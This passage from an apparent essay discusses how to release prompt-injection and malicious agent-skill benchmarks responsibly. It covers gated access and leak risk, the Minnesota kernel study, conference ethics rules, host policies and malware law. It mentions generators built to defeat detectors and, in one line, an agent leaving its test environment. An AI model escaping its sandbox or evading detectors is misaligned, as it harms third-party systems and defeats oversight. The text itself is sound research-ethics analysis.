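In a gated release, researchers share material only with people whose identity or purpose someone has checked. Supporters argue that this works because fairly few teams can test a detector properly and those teams can identify themselves, while casual attackers will look elsewhere. Ohm and colleagues set a precedent in this field in 2020, when they shared their collection of malicious packages on justified request.

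Gates do leak, and the risk grows with the number of recipients. If each of n recipients independently has a probability p of losing or passing on a copy, the chance of at least one leak is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each recipient has an independent 0.5% chance of leaking the benchmark, a figure used only for illustration, the chance of at least one leak is about 10% with 20 recipients and 63% with 200. A popular benchmark will probably leak eventually. Restricting access still helps, because the delay gives the makers of detectors and agents time to respond, and a leaked file is often harder for a beginner to find than one whose address is printed in a paper. Delay helps less with a generator, which stays useful after particular samples become easy to detect.

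Controlled access also creates problems for honest people. An independent researcher or a student may have no institution to vouch for them. Requests take time, and some will go unanswered when the person responsible changes jobs. The benchmark's makers may also be slow to approve a team that wants to check their work or one that sells a competing detector. Written criteria, a deadline for replies and a second person who can overrule a refusal would solve many of these problems.

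The terms of access must be consistent with each other. Users have to request access to *OpenSkillRisk*, a collection of high-risk agent skills, on Hugging Face. Under the access notice, they may not redistribute the skills or copy them into other agents' environments. But the page also lists the MIT licence, which normally allows anyone to copy and distribute the material it covers. The licence may be meant only for the benchmark's own software. If so, the page should make that clear, because a recipient could otherwise cite the licence as permission to share the skills.

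Another possibility is for developers to submit their detectors to the benchmark's host, which would run them on an isolated machine and return a verdict for each numbered sample. Mirkovic and Balenson make a related proposal for research materials that run readily on public research infrastructure and that others can extend. If only the host kept the samples, users wouldn't receive copies of the malware, so the number of users would no longer affect the risk of a leak. This arrangement wouldn't help a team that wants to train a detector or check labels by reading code, and some companies would be reluctant to hand over their products.

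For most injected samples, well-run gated access keeps most of the benefits of open release. Unrestricted release makes more sense when the attacks are already public or the payloads are inert. Researchers can't recall an open collection, but they can open a gated one later, once detectors can catch the attacks in it.

### The Linux kernel study

The best-known failure of ethics review in this area involved planted vulnerabilities. In 2020, two researchers at the University of Minnesota emailed deliberately flawed changes to the maintainers of the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs on most web servers, to see whether the maintainers would accept them. The researchers presented these changes, which they called "hypocrite commits", as ordinary fixes and had not asked for consent. IEEE S&P, a leading security conference, accepted their paper for its 2021 meeting.

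Several checks failed. The researchers later said they did not consult the university's ethics board at first because they hadn't thought of the work as research on people. When they did consult it, the board decided that the work wasn't human research. The conference's reviewers then accepted the paper. The researchers, the board and the reviewers had all overlooked or discounted the maintainers, even though the experiment took up their time and depended on their trust.

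The kernel developers intervened in April 2021, when a senior maintainer stopped accepting the university's contributions after more questionable changes arrived from it. Developers reviewed more than 400 of its earlier changes again, and the researchers withdrew the paper. None of the deliberate flaws had entered the kernel, but much of the resulting work fell on people who had never agreed to take part.

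In *Reflection, Education, Consistency*, a 2026 study of ethics rules at the four top security conferences, Hantke, Mrowczynski and colleagues name the case as one of the controversies that led conferences to act. IEEE S&P set up a research ethics committee, which its calls for papers have mentioned since 2022. USENIX Security, another of the four, required every 2025 paper to include an ethics section. It rejected more than 20% of first-round submissions, mainly because they lacked that section.

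Unlike the Minnesota study, an injection benchmark can be built from altered copies of a project, without involving its maintainers. This removes the main objection to that study, but also the usual reason for an ethics board to get involved. Such boards exist mostly to protect research participants. US federal rules bar them from counting the possible long-range effects of applying the findings among the risks they review, so a board could follow its rules without considering who might download the samples.

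Boards may also lack the expertise to answer that question. Hantke and colleagues cite earlier work that found boards lacked technical knowledge, and they note a recurring complaint that ethical review often happens only after the research is finished. Among other proposals, they discuss a federated board intended to make early review practical. Early review would be valuable for injection research because the most important choice may be whether to build a generator that learns to defeat defences, and that generator already exists by the time there is a paper to review.

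### What conferences required in 2026

USENIX required separate appendices on ethics and open science for its 2026 conference. Authors had to analyse how their work could affect different groups of people, or justify another approach, and confirm that their plans for after publication were ethical. They also had to list the artifacts (the materials needed to evaluate the paper) and share them with their submission. ACM CCS, also among the top four, referred its 2026 authors to the same ethics guidelines.

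*A Guide to Stakeholder Analysis for Cybersecurity Researchers* (2025) gives the background to the ethics requirement and lists disclosing tools and methods as one way research can help malicious actors. The groups affected by an injection benchmark would include anyone who might run an escaped sample, developers whose names may still be on malicious copies of their projects, and companies whose detectors did badly. These companies would have good reason to want the results before the public gets them.

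The two appendices can conflict, and the rules allow for this. USENIX let authors withhold artifacts to keep attackers from using a method before defences were in place, but reviewers judged the reason. If they disagreed with it, the authors had to share the material or have the paper rejected. For sensitive artifacts, USENIX recommended using the restricted-access feature of a permanent archive such as Zenodo and making everything else public. Authors who restricted material that wasn't sensitive could have their acceptance withdrawn.

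TrojanBench's release plan would probably satisfy these rules if the authors provided the controlled access they promised and explained why they withheld the generator. MalSkillBench would need an ethics appendix and a different host, since USENIX did not accept GitHub as a permanent archive. The December version of the ShieldNet paper would need both appendices. Papers posted online often lack sections that a conference version includes, so these comparisons apply only to the posted versions.

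USENIX's preliminary call for 2027 strongly encourages an ethics appendix but no longer requires one, on the view that established kinds of research need only limited ethical analysis. Reviewers will still assess ethics and can reject a paper over it. The open science appendix remains compulsory, and the call lists "adversarial risk" as an acceptable reason to keep an artifact private. Authors must therefore give a written justification for withholding a malicious sample but not for publishing one.

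This change goes in the wrong direction for injection benchmarks, although there is a reasonable argument for it. Interviewees told Hantke and colleagues that too much regulation could lead authors merely to comply, having a language model write the ethics section instead of thinking about the problem. A compulsory page on ethics might not have changed any of the three release decisions, but it would at least have made each team state its decision.

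USENIX's review rules also prevent authors who share live malware with reviewers from logging who downloads it. USENIX asks authors to let reviewers see artifacts even if the public never will, and reviewers must keep them confidential. But the links must be anonymous and free of tracking, to hide who wrote the paper and who is reviewing it. Authors could encrypt the archive and put the password in the submission, which would protect the samples if only the link leaked.

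Timing limits any conference's control over what is released. USENIX lets authors post their papers online during review, and authors in this field usually do. If they release the samples at the same time, rejecting the paper can't undo the release. Reviewers have more influence over the next team, which will want its own paper accepted.

### Websites and the law

Websites that host code and data can remove a release at any time. GitHub's rules allow malware and exploits for research but forbid using the site to support real attacks. GitHub clarified these rules in 2021, after critics objected to its removal of a researcher's demonstration of an attack on Microsoft's email server software. It reserves the right to restrict research material if people are abusing it widely, and asks owners to describe harmful content clearly and give a contact for security complaints. An unlabelled collection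 of convincing malicious projects would fit poorly with that policy.

Removing a repository works best when it is done quickly, because anyone who has already copied it keeps the copy and may have republished it. Hosts are more useful before release, because they supply the tools for controlling access. On Hugging Face, a dataset's owner can review each request or have the site approve requests automatically once users share their contact details. Automatic approval records who downloaded the data, but nobody checks their purpose, so it is closer to an open release than to a reviewed one. AI companies can also close the accounts of researchers who breach their terms, but this doesn't remove files that have already been published.

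Legal liability depends mostly on what the person releasing the material intended or expected. In the UK, the Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it an offence to supply a program believing that somebody is likely to use it for a computer crime, even if the supplier doesn't want that outcome. One factor in guidance for prosecutors in England and Wales has been whether the supplier circulated the program to a closed, vetted list of security professionals or posted it openly. A gated release may therefore reduce legal risk as well as practical risk.

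European Union law is narrower. A 2013 directive requires member states to outlaw distributing programs designed or adapted mainly for computer crime, but only when the distributor acts without authority and intends the programs to be used for crime. A benchmark published in good faith should fall outside that offence, though national laws can be stricter than the directive.

In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act deals mainly with unauthorised access and damage, not with publishing code. Since 2022, Justice Department policy has been not to prosecute good-faith security research, but this guides only federal prosecutors and does not prevent state prosecutions or private lawsuits. The policy would also be a weak defence for a team whose agent left its test environment and entered somebody else's system, because it describes good-faith research as work done in a way designed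 to avoid harm.
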